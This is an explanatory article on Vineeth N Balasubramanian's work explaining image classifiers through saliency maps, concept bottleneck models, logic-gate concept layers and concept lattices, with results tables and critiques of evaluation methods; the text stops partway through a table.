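# Vineeth N Balasubramanian's concept-based and counterfactual explanations of deep networks

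## Pixels, concepts and the case for explaining through concepts

Vineeth N Balasubramanian is a computer scientist at Microsoft Research India and a professor on leave from the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Hyderabad, according to his IIT biography. He and his students have built methods for explaining image classifiers. Some mark the pixels that mattered to the classifier's output, and others name attributes such as "whiskers".

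An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixel values of a photo and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. It may give "cat" a high score, for example, but it doesn't give a reason. It computes the scores through many layers of arithmetic on millions of learned numbers, none of which has a label that a person could read.

Researchers in explainable AI have several ways to explain why a network labels a photo "cat". A pixel attribution, or saliency map, marks the parts of the photo that most affected the "cat" score. A concept explanation uses attributes that a person can recognise and name, such as whiskers or furry skin. A counterfactual image shows how the photo would have looked if one attribute had been different. Methods also differ in when the explanation arises. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training, while an ante-hoc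 explanation is one the network learns to give during training.

### What a saliency map shows

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) introduced the saliency method for which Balasubramanian's group is best known. He is the paper's last author and presented the work at a conference in 2018. The method applies to convolutional networks, which pass a photo through layers of learned filters. The last of these layers outputs a stack of coarse grids, called feature maps, each with high values where a particular visual pattern occurs, such as fur or the outline of an ear.

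An earlier method, Grad-CAM, weights each grid by the average gradient of the "cat" score across its cells. The gradient at a cell is how fast the score would rise if the cell's value rose a little. Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted grids and stretches the sum over the photo as a heatmap. Averaging favours patterns that fill more cells. Chattopadhyay and colleagues give a toy example of three 80-cell grids, with patterns filling 15, 4 and 2 cells. If each filled cell has a gradient of 1, the weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest pattern barely shows in the heatmap. Similarly, in a photo of one large cat and two small ones, the small cats fade from the heatmap.

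Grad-CAM++ replaces the average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients. In the toy case, the coefficients give all three grids the same weight. In a real network, the coefficients depend on second and third derivatives of the score, but for common network designs these reduce to powers of the first derivative. The method therefore needs only one backward pass, as Grad-CAM does.

To test whether the heatmaps matched what the network relied on, the group kept only the highlighted parts of each photo and fed the result back in. On the ImageNet validation photos, the network's confidence fell by an average of 36.84% with Grad-CAM++ and 46.56% with Grad-CAM. On a second dataset, Grad-CAM did better on one of three measures. To study trust, the group asked thirteen people with no knowledge of deep learning to compare the two heatmaps for 250 photos, and divided one point per photo according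 to their votes. Grad-CAM++ received 109.69 points and Grad-CAM 56.08, and the rest went to "same".

That second result is weaker evidence than it looks. The photos came from five classes that the network recognised very well, and the participants, who knew the class, picked the map that best described the object. They would choose a heatmap covering the whole cat even if the network had relied on one ear. The study measured how convincing a map looks when the network is right, but didn't test whether a map helps people notice when the network is wrong.

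Even a sharper heatmap shows only a location, and the viewer has to supply the attribute. Heat over a cat's head fits whiskers, ears and fur equally well. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, ask the reader to imagine saliency maps for two cat photos, one of them brighter over the ears. Each map covers only one photo, so the pair doesn't show how much ears matter to "cat" in general, and the viewer cannot query the network about ears.

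Kim and colleagues then tested what people learn from saliency maps. They trained networks on photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each captioned with either the right word or a random one. They then tested the networks on photos without captions to estimate whether each network had relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, studied saliency maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The maps came from two other methods, so the result does not transfer directly to Grad-CAM++. Still, the caption sat in its own strip of the image, so the workers only had to judge which location mattered, which is what saliency maps should show best.

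### Testing a trained network for a concept

Kim and colleagues proposed an alternative called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). Like Grad-CAM++, it is post-hoc, but it explains predictions in terms of concepts. To find out whether whiskers matter to a network's "cat" score, a user takes the following steps.

1. Collect photos that show whiskers, and a second set of random photos. They need not come from the network's training data. In one test 30 photos per concept, found through an image search, were enough.
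2. Run both sets through the trained network and record the activations, which are the numbers that one chosen layer outputs for each photo.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the whisker activations from the random ones. The vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing to the whisker side, is the concept activation vector *v*.
4. For each photo *x* of a cat, compute how fast the "cat" score changes as the activations move a small step along *v*. This is the directional derivative *S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*a*(*x*)) · *v*, where *a*(*x*) stands for the layer's activations and *h* for the rest of the network, from that layer to the "cat" score.
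5. Report the share of cat photos for which *S*(*x*) is above zero.

A TCAV score of 0.9 therefore means that for nine cat photos in ten, a small step towards "whiskers" raises the "cat" score. It doesn't measure the size of the rise, only how often there is one. Since any collection of photos will produce some vector, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with fresh random photos, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5 in a t-test. This test removed "dotted", for example, which had scored high for zebras at one layer.

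With TCAV they confirmed that stripes matter to "zebra" in a standard network, and found that the concept "female" mattered to "apron", although nobody had trained the network to recognise gender. They also examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, on a scale from 0 to 4. For grade 1 it was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade, and it often graded mild cases too high. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight. TCAV helped locate the fault but offers no way to make that change.

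The method has other limits. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, point out that a TCAV score establishes only that a concept is related to a prediction. Several concepts may each be mildly related while the one that decides the matter is missing from the user's list. (They also write that people shown TCAV scores in the caption experiment almost always answered correctly. The experiment as Kim and colleagues describe it showed its workers saliency maps only; for TCAV, the finding was that the scores themselves tracked the right answer.)

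The choice of example photos also matters a good deal. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) computed vectors for 32 concepts in one network, using two photo collections. The two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. They also found that the concepts in an explanation are often harder for a network to learn than the class they are meant to explain. A related method explained "bathroom" through toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors, all of which are harder to learn than "bathroom", so it is doubtful that a network relies on them to recognise bathrooms.

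### Building the concepts in

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) computes concepts as an intermediate step in its prediction. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe it as two functions applied in sequence, *f*(*g*(*x*)). The function *g* turns the photo *x* into concept values, for instance 0.9 for "whiskers" and 0.02 for "hooves", and *f* predicts the class from those values alone. The drawback is that somebody has to label the training photos with concepts as well as classes.

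This structure allows a concept intervention, in which a person changes "whiskers" from 0.9 to 0, runs *f* again, and checks whether the model still predicts "cat". Koh and colleagues stress that the edit changes only a value inside the model, so it doesn't show cause and effect in the world. They argue that the same test isn't possible with a post-hoc probe such as TCAV's linear classifier, because even if some combination of activations predicts whiskers well, nobody knows how to alter the activations to change whiskers alone.

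They tested the design on 36,369 knee x-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs, and on 11,788 photos of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. On the x-rays, a CBM that learned both functions together graded arthritis with an error of 0.418 on a four-step scale, against 0.441 for an ordinary network. On the birds, it did slightly worse than the ordinary network, naming the wrong species 19.9% of the time against 17.5%, and versions that learned the two functions separately were wrong about 24% of the time. Replacing two of the ten x-ray concepts with their true values cut the grading error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. These corrections came from the dataset's labels, not from a radiologist, and Koh and colleagues call the corresponding bird results optimistic because they assume experts who never misjudge a concept.

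A concept's name also doesn't guarantee that the model has learned that concept. When Koh and colleagues trained an x-ray model with little weight on predicting the concepts correctly, giving it the true concept values made its grades slightly less accurate. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, applied post-hoc methods to CBMs and found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. Interventions can help expose such cases. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) uses both correct and deliberately wrong concept values, because a model that bypasses its concepts should respond less to either.

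### The accountability argument

Balasubramanian gave his reasons for building explanations into networks in *Toward Explainable Deep Learning*, a two-page article in *Communications of the ACM* in November 2022. He had already made parts of the case in *Going beyond what and asking why* (2018), a talk to practitioners in Bangalore. There he compared a bad film recommendation, which wastes 500 rupees and three hours, with errors in medical diagnosis or in a cockpit. He argued that accuracy cannot be the only objective where mistakes are so serious, and listed a "human-understandable rationale", trust and "enhanced control and robustness" among the things machine learning still needed.

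The article starts with the people who receive explanations. A data scientist wants to improve the model, a regulator wants to know whether its decisions are fair, and a customer support agent has a query to answer. Because their needs differ, Balasubramanian calls for a "multipronged technical approach" that offers a choice to suit the application and the user. In a talk at Banff that year, *Causal Perspectives in Explaining Neural Network Models*, Balasubramanian (2022) similarly distinguished what explainability means for a model's users from what it means for its builders.

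Balasubramanian's next premise is that a post-hoc method may leave one module to predict and another to explain, which makes it hard to account for errors. Suppose a network labels a fox "cat" and a separate method produces a heatmap centred on the ears. The ears may have misled the network, or the network may have relied on something else and the heatmap is wrong. Whoever has to answer for the mistake does not know whether to repair the network or the explanation method. His 2018 slides had already raised this as an open question: "Who owns the explanation? Model or explanation methodology?"

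He concludes from this that ante-hoc methods help provide accountability, since the network that predicts also learns to explain. His example is his group's 2022 framework, in which a network learns concepts such as "furry skin or whiskers" while it learns to classify.

The responsibility premise is sound within limits, and it is relevant even to Grad-CAM++, which uses no second trained network, only a formula applied to the classifier's own gradients. But Grad-CAM applies a different formula to the same network and photo and gets a different heatmap, and the "cat" score does not show which heatmap is right.

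The step to the conclusion is less secure. Training a network to predict and explain at once removes the separate module, but it does not make the prediction depend on the explanation. Koh and colleagues give the counterexample of a network that outputs concepts and a class side by side from shared layers, where changing the concept values by hand leaves the class unchanged. Locating an error requires a prediction that has to pass through the concepts. If a CBM labels the fox "cat", a person can check whether *g* produced the wrong concept values or *f* derived the wrong class from correct ones. This check works only to the extent that each value represents the concept it is named after.

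Balasubramanian does not argue for concepts over pixels in the article. He calls the question of which part of an image a model used "essential" for checking predictions against human understanding, and he presents Grad-CAM++ as one of his group's contributions. In his Banff slides, he includes feature-level versus concept-level explanations in a list of contrasts, without ranking either above the other. The argument for concepts comes from Yeh and colleagues, who hold that pixel weights may fail to explain a prediction at the right level of abstraction because people often reason in concepts. Preferring concepts to pixels is independent of preferring explanations learned during training. A network can also learn to mark pixels during training, as in a self-driving system cited by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, where a trained attention model picks out image regions, and this could satisfy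 someone persuaded by the accountability argument.

His opening premise also limits when ante-hoc methods should be preferred, because if different users need different explanations, some will need post-hoc ones. Kim and colleagues point out that building a model to be interpretable from the start can take substantial resources for people who already have one that works well.

Balasubramanian leaves open how one can "truly evaluate" an explanation, which method suits which problem, whether any theoretical guarantees exist, and what place correlation has alongside causation. He suggests treating explainability as a question of the interface between people and machines, and developing standards for specifying what users require so that methods can be measured against them. He also warns that complete transparency can open security loopholes for malicious actors, and he wants this risk weighed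 before any large-scale use in India.

His preference appears to have grown stronger since then. Balasubramanian's *Curriculum Vitae* lists talks including "Moving from Post-hoc to Ante-hoc Explainability in Deep Learning Models" (January 2023), "Moving Beyond an Afterthought: Toward Learning via Explanations" (2024) and "Learning Beyond Prediction: Concepts, Logic, and Reasoning" (between October 2025 and June 2026). His Microsoft Research page now lists multimodal and reasoning models first, with "trustworthy/safe AI, human-in-the-loop AI and healthcare" as applications. These titles and interests indicate a direction, but the reasoning behind it has to come from the 2022 article.

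### How many concepts a person can use

Explaining a network through concepts assumes that people can use a list of concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this assumption on 125 Mechanical Turk workers, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Each worker saw one of four kinds of explanation for a network that classifies scenes such as bedrooms and corn fields. Three groups got explanations made of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, each of which added to or subtracted from a scene's score. The fourth group got only ten example photos for each class.

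For each of ten photos, workers in the concept groups marked every concept as present or absent, while the interface updated the scores of four candidate scenes. They then chose the scene they thought the network had predicted. The researchers used only photos for which the explanation, given correct concept labels, gave the network's actual prediction, so a worker who marked every concept correctly would have got every photo right. The accuracy figures below for the concept groups treat the scene that scored highest from each worker's marks as that worker's answer.

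| Explanation | Median time per photo | Concepts recognised | Network's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photos | 11.6 seconds | none to mark | 60.0% |

With more concepts, people took longer and recognised a smaller share of them. The advantage of concepts over plain example photos was under five percentage points, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 points, which is too small to count in their favour. This result is a reason not to assume that naming attributes helps people anticipate what a network will do.

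The figure of 32 comes mainly from another part of the study. Workers saw how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts matched the network's output, and picked the one they preferred. About 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64, so 32 is the upper end of what most people wanted. Nobody had to work through more than 32 concepts, and recognition was already declining between 8 and 16.

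The knee x-ray model, with ten concepts, is well within this rough limit, while the bird model, with 112, far exceeds it. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect the recognition results to hold regardless of a person's knowledge of machine learning, but acknowledge that developers debugging a model may accept longer explanations than lay users. They did not test specialists on concepts from their own field, such as radiologists looking for bone spurs, although Koh and colleagues had designed the intervention for such users.

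## Learning concepts and classes together

CBMs need concept labels, which most photo collections lack. Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues, with Balasubramanian as last author, tried to remove that requirement in *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, presented in 2022 at CVPR, a computer vision conference. Their framework attaches a concept layer to an ordinary classifier and trains the two together, with or without concept labels. Balasubramanian cites it in his case for ante-hoc methods.

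### Two paths from one encoder

An encoder, which makes up most of the network, turns a photo into a list of features. The ordinary classifier computes class scores directly from these features. Alongside it, a concept layer converts the same features into concept values like those in a CBM. A concept classifier then predicts the class from those values alone, using a single layer of weights, so each class score is a weighted sum of the concept values. During training, a decoder is also trained to rebuild the photo from the concept values.

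Write *x* for the photo, *y* for its correct class and *p*(*x*) for the ordinary classifier's prediction. Write *c* for the concept values, *s*(*c*) for the concept classifier's prediction and *x̂* for the rebuilt photo. Training minimises this sum:

*C*(*y*, *p*(*x*)) + α *R*(*x*, *x̂*) + β *F*(*p*(*x*), *s*(*c*))

*C* is the classification loss, which is high when the ordinary classifier gives the correct class a low score. *R* is the reconstruction loss, which measures how much the rebuilt photo differs from the original. *F* is the fidelity loss, which measures how much the two classifiers' predictions differ. The weights α and β set how much *R* and *F* count relative to *C*.

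The concept classifier learns to imitate the ordinary one, including its mistakes, because no term in this sum compares *s*(*c*) with the correct class. This is appropriate for a module meant to explain what the network does. All the parts train together, so any change that makes the encoder's features better for concepts also changes the ordinary classifier's input, whereas a post-hoc method leaves the network unchanged.

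The decoder is meant to make the concept values retain what is in the photo. When Sarkar and colleagues trained a version without it on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photos in ten classes, the photos that scored highest on a given concept no longer had anything visible in common. That version was slightly more accurate, but they accept the decoder's loss of accuracy for the sake of trust.

Two more terms are optional. If the photos come with concept labels *a*, the group adds μ *E*(*c*, *a*), which penalises concept values that differ from the labels. If there are no labels, the group can add a term with weight γ for a side task in which each photo is turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and the network predicts the angle from the concept values. On AwA2, a set of animal photos, the rotation task raised accuracy from concepts alone only slightly, from 79.29% to 79.77%, while the ordinary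 classifier's accuracy fell from 81.04% to 79.89%.

### How it differs from TCAV, SENN and CBMs

TCAV examines a finished network for concepts that a user has chosen, whereas this framework learns its concepts during training. Its closest relative is the self-explaining neural network (SENN), which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) introduced in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. A SENN also learns concepts without labels, with the help of a decoder. It computes each class score as

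θ₁(*x*)*c*₁(*x*) + θ₂(*x*)*c*₂(*x*) + …

where *c*ᵢ(*x*) is how strongly concept *i* is present and θᵢ(*x*) is its relevance to the class in this particular photo. If whiskers have a value of 0.9 and a relevance of 2, and hooves have a value of 0.1 and a relevance of −3, the "cat" score is 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5. The values and relevances together are the explanation. A penalty in training keeps the relevances from changing abruptly between similar photos.

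In a SENN, a separate network produces the relevances and holds most of the model's capacity. For CIFAR-10, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola gave the relevance network eight layers and the concept encoder three. Sarkar and colleagues drop the relevance network and use the concept classifier's fixed weights instead. Their framework needs about 60% of the memory and training time of a SENN, but about one and a half times that of a CBM, mostly because of the decoder. They discard the decoder after training, so making a prediction takes about the same resources as with a CBM.

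Newer CBMs can take their concept labels from vision-language models instead of people, as Debot and Marra (2025) note in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*. The 2022 framework makes the labels optional, but its prediction no longer has to pass through the concepts. Sarkar and colleagues separated the concept and prediction paths so that the model would not "sacrifice much of the predictive performance" and people could use it with whatever labels they had.

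### The 2022 results

The group tested the framework on four datasets with ResNet-18 as the main network. ResNet-18 was small even in 2022, so the figures are useful for comparing designs but of little use for judging what classifiers can do now. AwA2 has 37,322 photos of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 labelled attributes. The bird dataset, CUB, has 6,033 photos and 312 attributes in the version they used. Koh and colleagues, whose CBM did much better on birds, had nearly twice as many photos. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 have no concept labels, so the group let the network learn 100 concepts for ImageNet and ten for CIFAR-10.

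In the table, "concepts alone" is the accuracy of the concept classifier, and fidelity is the share of photos on which the two classifiers predict the same class. The last column gives the accuracy of an earlier method trained with the same kind of labels. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Concept labels | Ordinary classifier | Concepts alone | Fidelity | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
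| CIFAR-10 | no | 91.68 | 90.86 | 99.11 | SENN 84.50 |
| ImageNet | no | 65.09 | 59.73 | 90.22 | SENN 58.55 |
| AwA2 | no | 81.04 | 79.29 | 97.84 | SENN 76.41 |
| AwA2 | yes | 85.70 | 83.30 | 97.19 | CBM 81.61 |
| CUB | no | 63.05 | 61.49 | 97.52 | SENN 58.81 |
| CUB | yes | 65.28 | 62.59 | 95.87 | CBM 64.17 |

The main accuracies reported are those of the ordinary classifier, and the framework is more accurate in every comparison in the table. With concept labels, it beat the CBM by four points on AwA2 and one point on CUB, and without them it beat SENN by six and a half points on ImageNet.

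But the ordinary classifier doesn't use the concepts, while a CBM's prediction depends on them entirely and a SENN's is a sum over them. The "Concepts alone" column is therefore the fairer comparison. There the framework still beats the CBM on AwA2, but on CUB it scores 62.59% against the CBM's 64.17%. Its lead over SENN on ImageNet shrinks to 1.2 points, or to 0.2 if we use the 58.73% that another table in the paper gives for the same quantity. Accuracy from concepts alone is one of the explainability measures, so the paper's claim that the method "consistently outperforms the baseline methods" on them is too strong.

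### Does the design provide accountability?

The 2022 framework has the side-by-side layout that Koh and colleagues describe, in which correcting a concept value doesn't change the class the network predicts. If the network labels a fox "cat" while the concept classifier predicts "fox", a person still has to work out whether to fix the network or the explanation, as with a post-hoc method.

On ImageNet, fidelity is 90.22%, so the concept classifier and the network predict different classes for about one photo in ten. The accuracies show that in more than half of these cases the network is right and the concept classifier is wrong, so the explanation supports a wrong class when the network's answer was correct. On the animals and birds, the two disagree on between two and four photos in a hundred. Even there, agreement shows only that the concept classifier imitates the network well, not that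 the network reached its answer through the concepts.

Anyone who wants the stronger property could discard the ordinary classifier and rely on the concept classifier. That would turn the framework into a kind of bottleneck model and lower accuracy by 2.4 points on AwA2 with labels, or 5.4 on ImageNet. The loss was much larger when Garg, Vemuri and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Advancing Ante Hoc Explainable Models through Generative Adversarial Networks*, re-ran the framework on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of tiny photos. The ordinary classifier was right 64.46% of the time and the concept classifier 44.65%, so the two must disagree on at least 19.8% of photos. They then replaced the decoder with an image generator trained against a second network, which is trained to tell generated images from real ones. In their main comparison, the best versions improved the ordinary classifier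 by about a point and the concept classifier by less than a point, which left the gap at around 20 points.

Debot and Marra's results suggest that this is a general risk when a model can bypass its concepts. They studied CBMs with a side channel, which carries extra information to the class prediction without passing through the concepts. They replaced the side channel's content with something that doesn't depend on the input, and scored each model by how often its prediction stayed the same. Models trained only for accuracy scored low, sometimes even when the concepts contained everything the task required.

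Penalizing disagreement between the two modes raised the score and, in one comparison on photos of celebrities, lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. Debot and Marra did not test the 2022 framework, whose fidelity loss is a similar penalty with a different effect. In Debot and Marra's models, the penalty makes a single predictor rely less on the side channel and more on the concepts. In the 2022 framework, it brings two predictors into agreement, but one of them still takes no input from the concepts.

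### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Sarkar and colleagues call accuracy from concepts alone "faithfulness". Other researchers usually use the word for how well an explanation reflects what the network computes, and a set of concepts can predict the correct class well without doing that. In their supplement, Sarkar and colleagues report keeping only the parts of each ImageNet photo that Grad-CAM had marked and feeding the altered photo to the network. This gave 47.48% accuracy, against 59.73% from their concepts. But the concept classifier had been trained on concept values, whereas the network had been trained on whole photos and not on altered ones. The gap may reflect this difference as much as the quality of the explanations.

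They also devised an intervention test, which scales all concept values to between 0 and 1, sets every value above a threshold to zero, and predicts the class from what remains. If the strong concepts matter, accuracy should fall sharply, so lower accuracy is better. On AwA2, accuracy fell to 35.92% for the framework with concept labels, 40.29% for the CBM and 61.39% for SENN.

This result is weaker evidence about the framework than about the CBM. Zeroing a CBM's concepts changes the model's actual prediction, but in the framework it changes only the output of the concept classifier. Concepts are that classifier's only input, so it is bound to perform worse when the strongest ones are removed. The number of concepts zeroed also depends on how many lie above the threshold, which can differ between models for reasons unrelated to the quality of the explanations.

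Tests of this kind can mislead for more general reasons. Kumar and Ahuja point out in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026) that setting a concept to zero may not remove it and may disturb others. The altered values may also be unlike any the network produces from a real photo, and its behaviour on such inputs is unpredictable. This seems likely to happen when all of an animal's strong attributes are erased.

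They also tested the measures themselves. They took a perfect explanation of a network's last layer, kept its concepts, and replaced each concept's importance with a random number. The top class computed from the explanation still matched the network's for 97.5% of photos, but the error in the class probabilities was 0.862 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fidelity measures how often the top classes match, so an explanation can have a fidelity of 97% and still weigh its concepts wrongly.

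Kumar and Ahuja then compared seven post-hoc methods that discover concepts without labels, and found none of them faithful. One method matched the top class on 99.7% of photos but had a probability error of 0.384, and the lowest error was 0.195. They did not test the 2022 framework or CBMs, which they treat as a separate kind of model, so their results do not show that the framework's explanations are unfaithful. The framework meets their standard in one respect, because its concept classifier is a simple weighted sum that a person could follow. Its fidelity loss, as Garg and colleagues describe it, compares the two classifiers' outputs for every class, but the published fidelity figures cover only the top class and do not show how well the rest of the output matches.

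### Naming concepts that nobody labelled

When the framework learns without concept labels, its concepts have numbers instead of names. To find out what concept 7 stands for, a person looks at the photos with the highest values for it and decides what they have in common. On ImageNet, these photos showed tigers, cheetahs and other cats, and Sarkar and colleagues read the concept as cat-like faces. Someone else might have said "fur" or "whiskers", and neither the photos alone nor a heatmap would show which reading is right.

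The group found some support for their readings. They trained the framework on AwA2 with and without labels, and the photos for one unlabelled concept resembled those for the labelled concept "long neck". On the birds, another unlabelled concept resembled "red wings". These are selected examples, matched by eye. They also report that unlabelled concept values are closer to the true attribute labels than SENN's are (0.97 against 0.99 on AwA2, where lower is better). The difference is small and hard to interpret, because unlabelled training doesn't tie any concept to a particular attribute.

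On CIFAR-10, most of the learned concepts corresponded to a single class, such as cats or frogs. Explaining that a photo is a cat because the cat concept is high tells the user almost nothing. Changing the number of concepts didn't solve this. With five, the network left out whole classes, and with fifteen it had two concepts each for horses, trucks and cars. Reported accuracy stayed between 91.51% and 91.68% throughout, as one would expect from a classifier that doesn't depend on the concepts, so accuracy doesn't help in choosing how many concepts to use.

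Other networks use example images to make the prediction, comparing regions of a photo with learned prototypes that correspond to patches of training photos. In *Proto2Proto*, another paper from Balasubramanian's group, Keswani, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to match a larger one's prototypes. This raised the small network's accuracy on bird photos from 75.47% to 79.80% and brought its prototypes much closer to the larger network's.

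## Combining concepts by logic and by hierarchy

A standard CBM computes each class score as a weighted sum of concept values and learns all its concepts at one layer, just before the class prediction. Balasubramanian's group later published two models, LogicCBMs and FoCA CBMs, that relax these restrictions. In both, the prediction still has to pass through the concepts, unlike in the group's 2022 framework.

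### What a weighted sum cannot express

*LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the arctic fox, whose fur is white or brown depending on conditions, but not both. Let *a* be 1 if the fur is white and *b* be 1 if it is brown, and suppose a model answers "arctic fox" whenever *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* exceeds a threshold *t*.

- White alone and brown alone must both pass, so *w*₁ > *t* and *w*₂ > *t*, which gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*.
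- Neither colour must fail, so *t* ≥ 0, and both together must fail, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t* ≤ 2*t*, which contradicts the first line.

So no choice of weights and threshold can express "exactly one", or exclusive or (XOR). A CBM with many classes can sometimes avoid this limit, because it computes a sum for each class and compares them. If animals with neither colour belong to one class and animals with both belong to another, suitable weights can give the fox the highest score when an animal has exactly one colour.

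### Logic gates that a network can learn

LogicCBMs add a layer of logic gates between the concepts and the classes. Ordinary gates accept only 0 or 1, which provides no gradient for training, so the group uses formulas that also work for values in between. For XOR the formula is *a* + *b* − 2*ab*, which is the probability that exactly one of the two concepts is true if we treat their values as independent probabilities. If "white fur" has a value of 0.9 and "brown fur" 0.2, the result is 1.1 − 0.36 = 0.74. If both are 0.9, it drops to 0.18.

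Two yes-or-no inputs have four combinations, and a gate outputs yes or no for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates, including AND, OR, XOR and "if *a* then *b*".

1. Each logic neuron receives a pair of concepts.
2. It computes all 16 gates on their values.
3. It multiplies each result by a learned weight and outputs the largest product. The 16 weights are never negative and add up to 1.
4. The model computes each class score as a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs, which the group calls predicates.

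Because of the third step, one neuron can apply different gates to different photos. Suppose it gives XOR a weight of 0.7 and OR a weight of 0.3. For values of 0.9 and 0.2, it applies XOR, which scores 0.52 against 0.28 for OR. For 0.9 and 0.9, it applies OR, which scores 0.30 against 0.13 for XOR. A label such as "white XOR brown" would simplify what this neuron does by leaving out OR.

The table gives accuracies in percent. In the second row, a small neural network replaces the weighted sum. In the last row, only AND, OR, the two constants, each input, and each input's negation remain.

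| Model | CUB (birds) | AwA2 (animals) | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 75.20 | 88.81 | 55.39 |
| CBM with a small network | 72.63 | 89.15 | 65.00 |
| LogicCBM, 16 gates | 81.13 | 90.04 | 68.46 |
| LogicCBM, 8 gates | 63.32 | 86.39 | 59.45 |

On SUN, a dataset of more than 500 kinds of scene, the LogicCBM and the standard CBM tied at about 85%.

The strongest evidence for the gates comes from the bird images, where they added almost six points while the small network lowered accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the small network alone accounted for most of the gain. The eight-gate result suggests the richer gates matter, but that version leaves out seven other gates along with XOR, so it does not test the arctic fox problem separately.

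That problem can't explain the gains on AwA2 and CIFAR-100, whose concept labels describe classes rather than individual photos. Every raccoon in AwA2 is labeled "black", "white" and "gray", whatever the photo shows. As long as no two classes have the same list of labels, a weighted sum can tell the correct lists apart by scoring how closely each one matches. The gates may help on these datasets because the network's concept values are imperfect, or because the gates give the model more capacity.

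To check whether the gates learn correct rules, the group generated CLEVR-Logic, a set of computer-drawn images of spheres, cones, cubes and cylinders. Each class follows a known rule, such as "a sphere or a cone, but not both". The LogicCBM recovered these rules with no errors in two training runs, including rules about three shapes that needed a second logic layer. An earlier rule-learning method had error rates of 0.4% to 1.7%.

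Extra logic layers did not help on real photos. Accuracy on the bird photos fell from 81.55% with one layer to 77.62% with two and 58.76% with three. The deeper versions also had fewer neurons per layer, which may account for some of the drop.

### Random pairs and the meaning of a rule

Vemuri and colleagues found that random pairs of concepts worked as well as learned ones, so they use random pairs, which require less computation. They suggest that random pairs work because the rest of the model can learn useful relationships from whatever pairs it gets, and because there are enough neurons for suitable rules to emerge in some of them.

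This weakens the rules as explanations. The 312 bird concepts form 48,516 pairs, but the model has only 250 logic neurons, so a given pair has roughly a 1 in 200 chance of being included. If "white fur" and "brown fur" were among 312 such concepts, the model would probably never compare them. On CLEVR-Logic, four shapes form only six pairs and each layer has 15 neurons, so success there is little evidence that the model can find the right pair among thousands.

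A rule built on a random pair can still correctly describe part of the network's computation. One published rule for the ringed kingfisher is that a spotted wing pattern implies black upper parts. A person could use this rule to trace a prediction but should not take it as a fact about kingfishers, because a model with different pairs would probably reach similar accuracy through different rules. Tracing a prediction in full would also require reading 250 predicates, far more than the rough limit of 32 concepts from Ramaswamy and colleagues' study.

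### Concept Correction Gain

The group also introduced Concept Correction Gain (CCG), which measures how much correcting one misleading concept helps a model. For a misclassified photo, the procedure picks the concept whose weight differs most between the predicted class and the correct class. It replaces that concept's value with the true one and records how much the probability of the correct class rises. For example, if pointy ears led a network to call a dog "cat", switching off "pointy ears" should make "dog" more likely. In a LogicCBM, the procedure corrects a predicate, which contains two concepts, so the other models get two corrections each.

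On the bird dataset, LogicCBM had a CCG of 0.52, compared with 0.21 for the standard CBM. It also scored higher on AwA2 (0.49 against 0.38), CIFAR-100 (0.41 against 0.08) and SUN (0.62 against 0.25).

Vemuri and colleagues present CCG as a worst-case measure, but it averages only over photos that the correction fixes. A model that gained 0.5 on one photo and stayed wrong on 99 would score higher than a model that gained 0.2 on each of 50 photos. Readers therefore also need the share of errors fixed to interpret CCG. The group reports this share for a separate test on the bird dataset, with randomly chosen corrections, and LogicCBM also did best on that test. Together, the two results are reasonable evidence that its predictions respond well to corrections, at least on that dataset.

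### General attributes first, specific ones later

The early layers of an image classifier tend to respond to textures and other general features, and later layers to features of particular classes. But a standard CBM learns general concepts like "animal" and specific ones like "long orange beak" at the same layer. In *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning*, Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) place general attributes earlier in the network than specific ones. They call this model a FoCA CBM, after formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that sorts objects by the attributes they share.

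The sorting produces a lattice. The example below adds a few attributes to one from the paper. Each row pairs a group of classes with all the attributes they share.

| Level | Classes | Shared attributes |
|---|---|---|
| General | dog, cat, tiger | animal, vertebrate |
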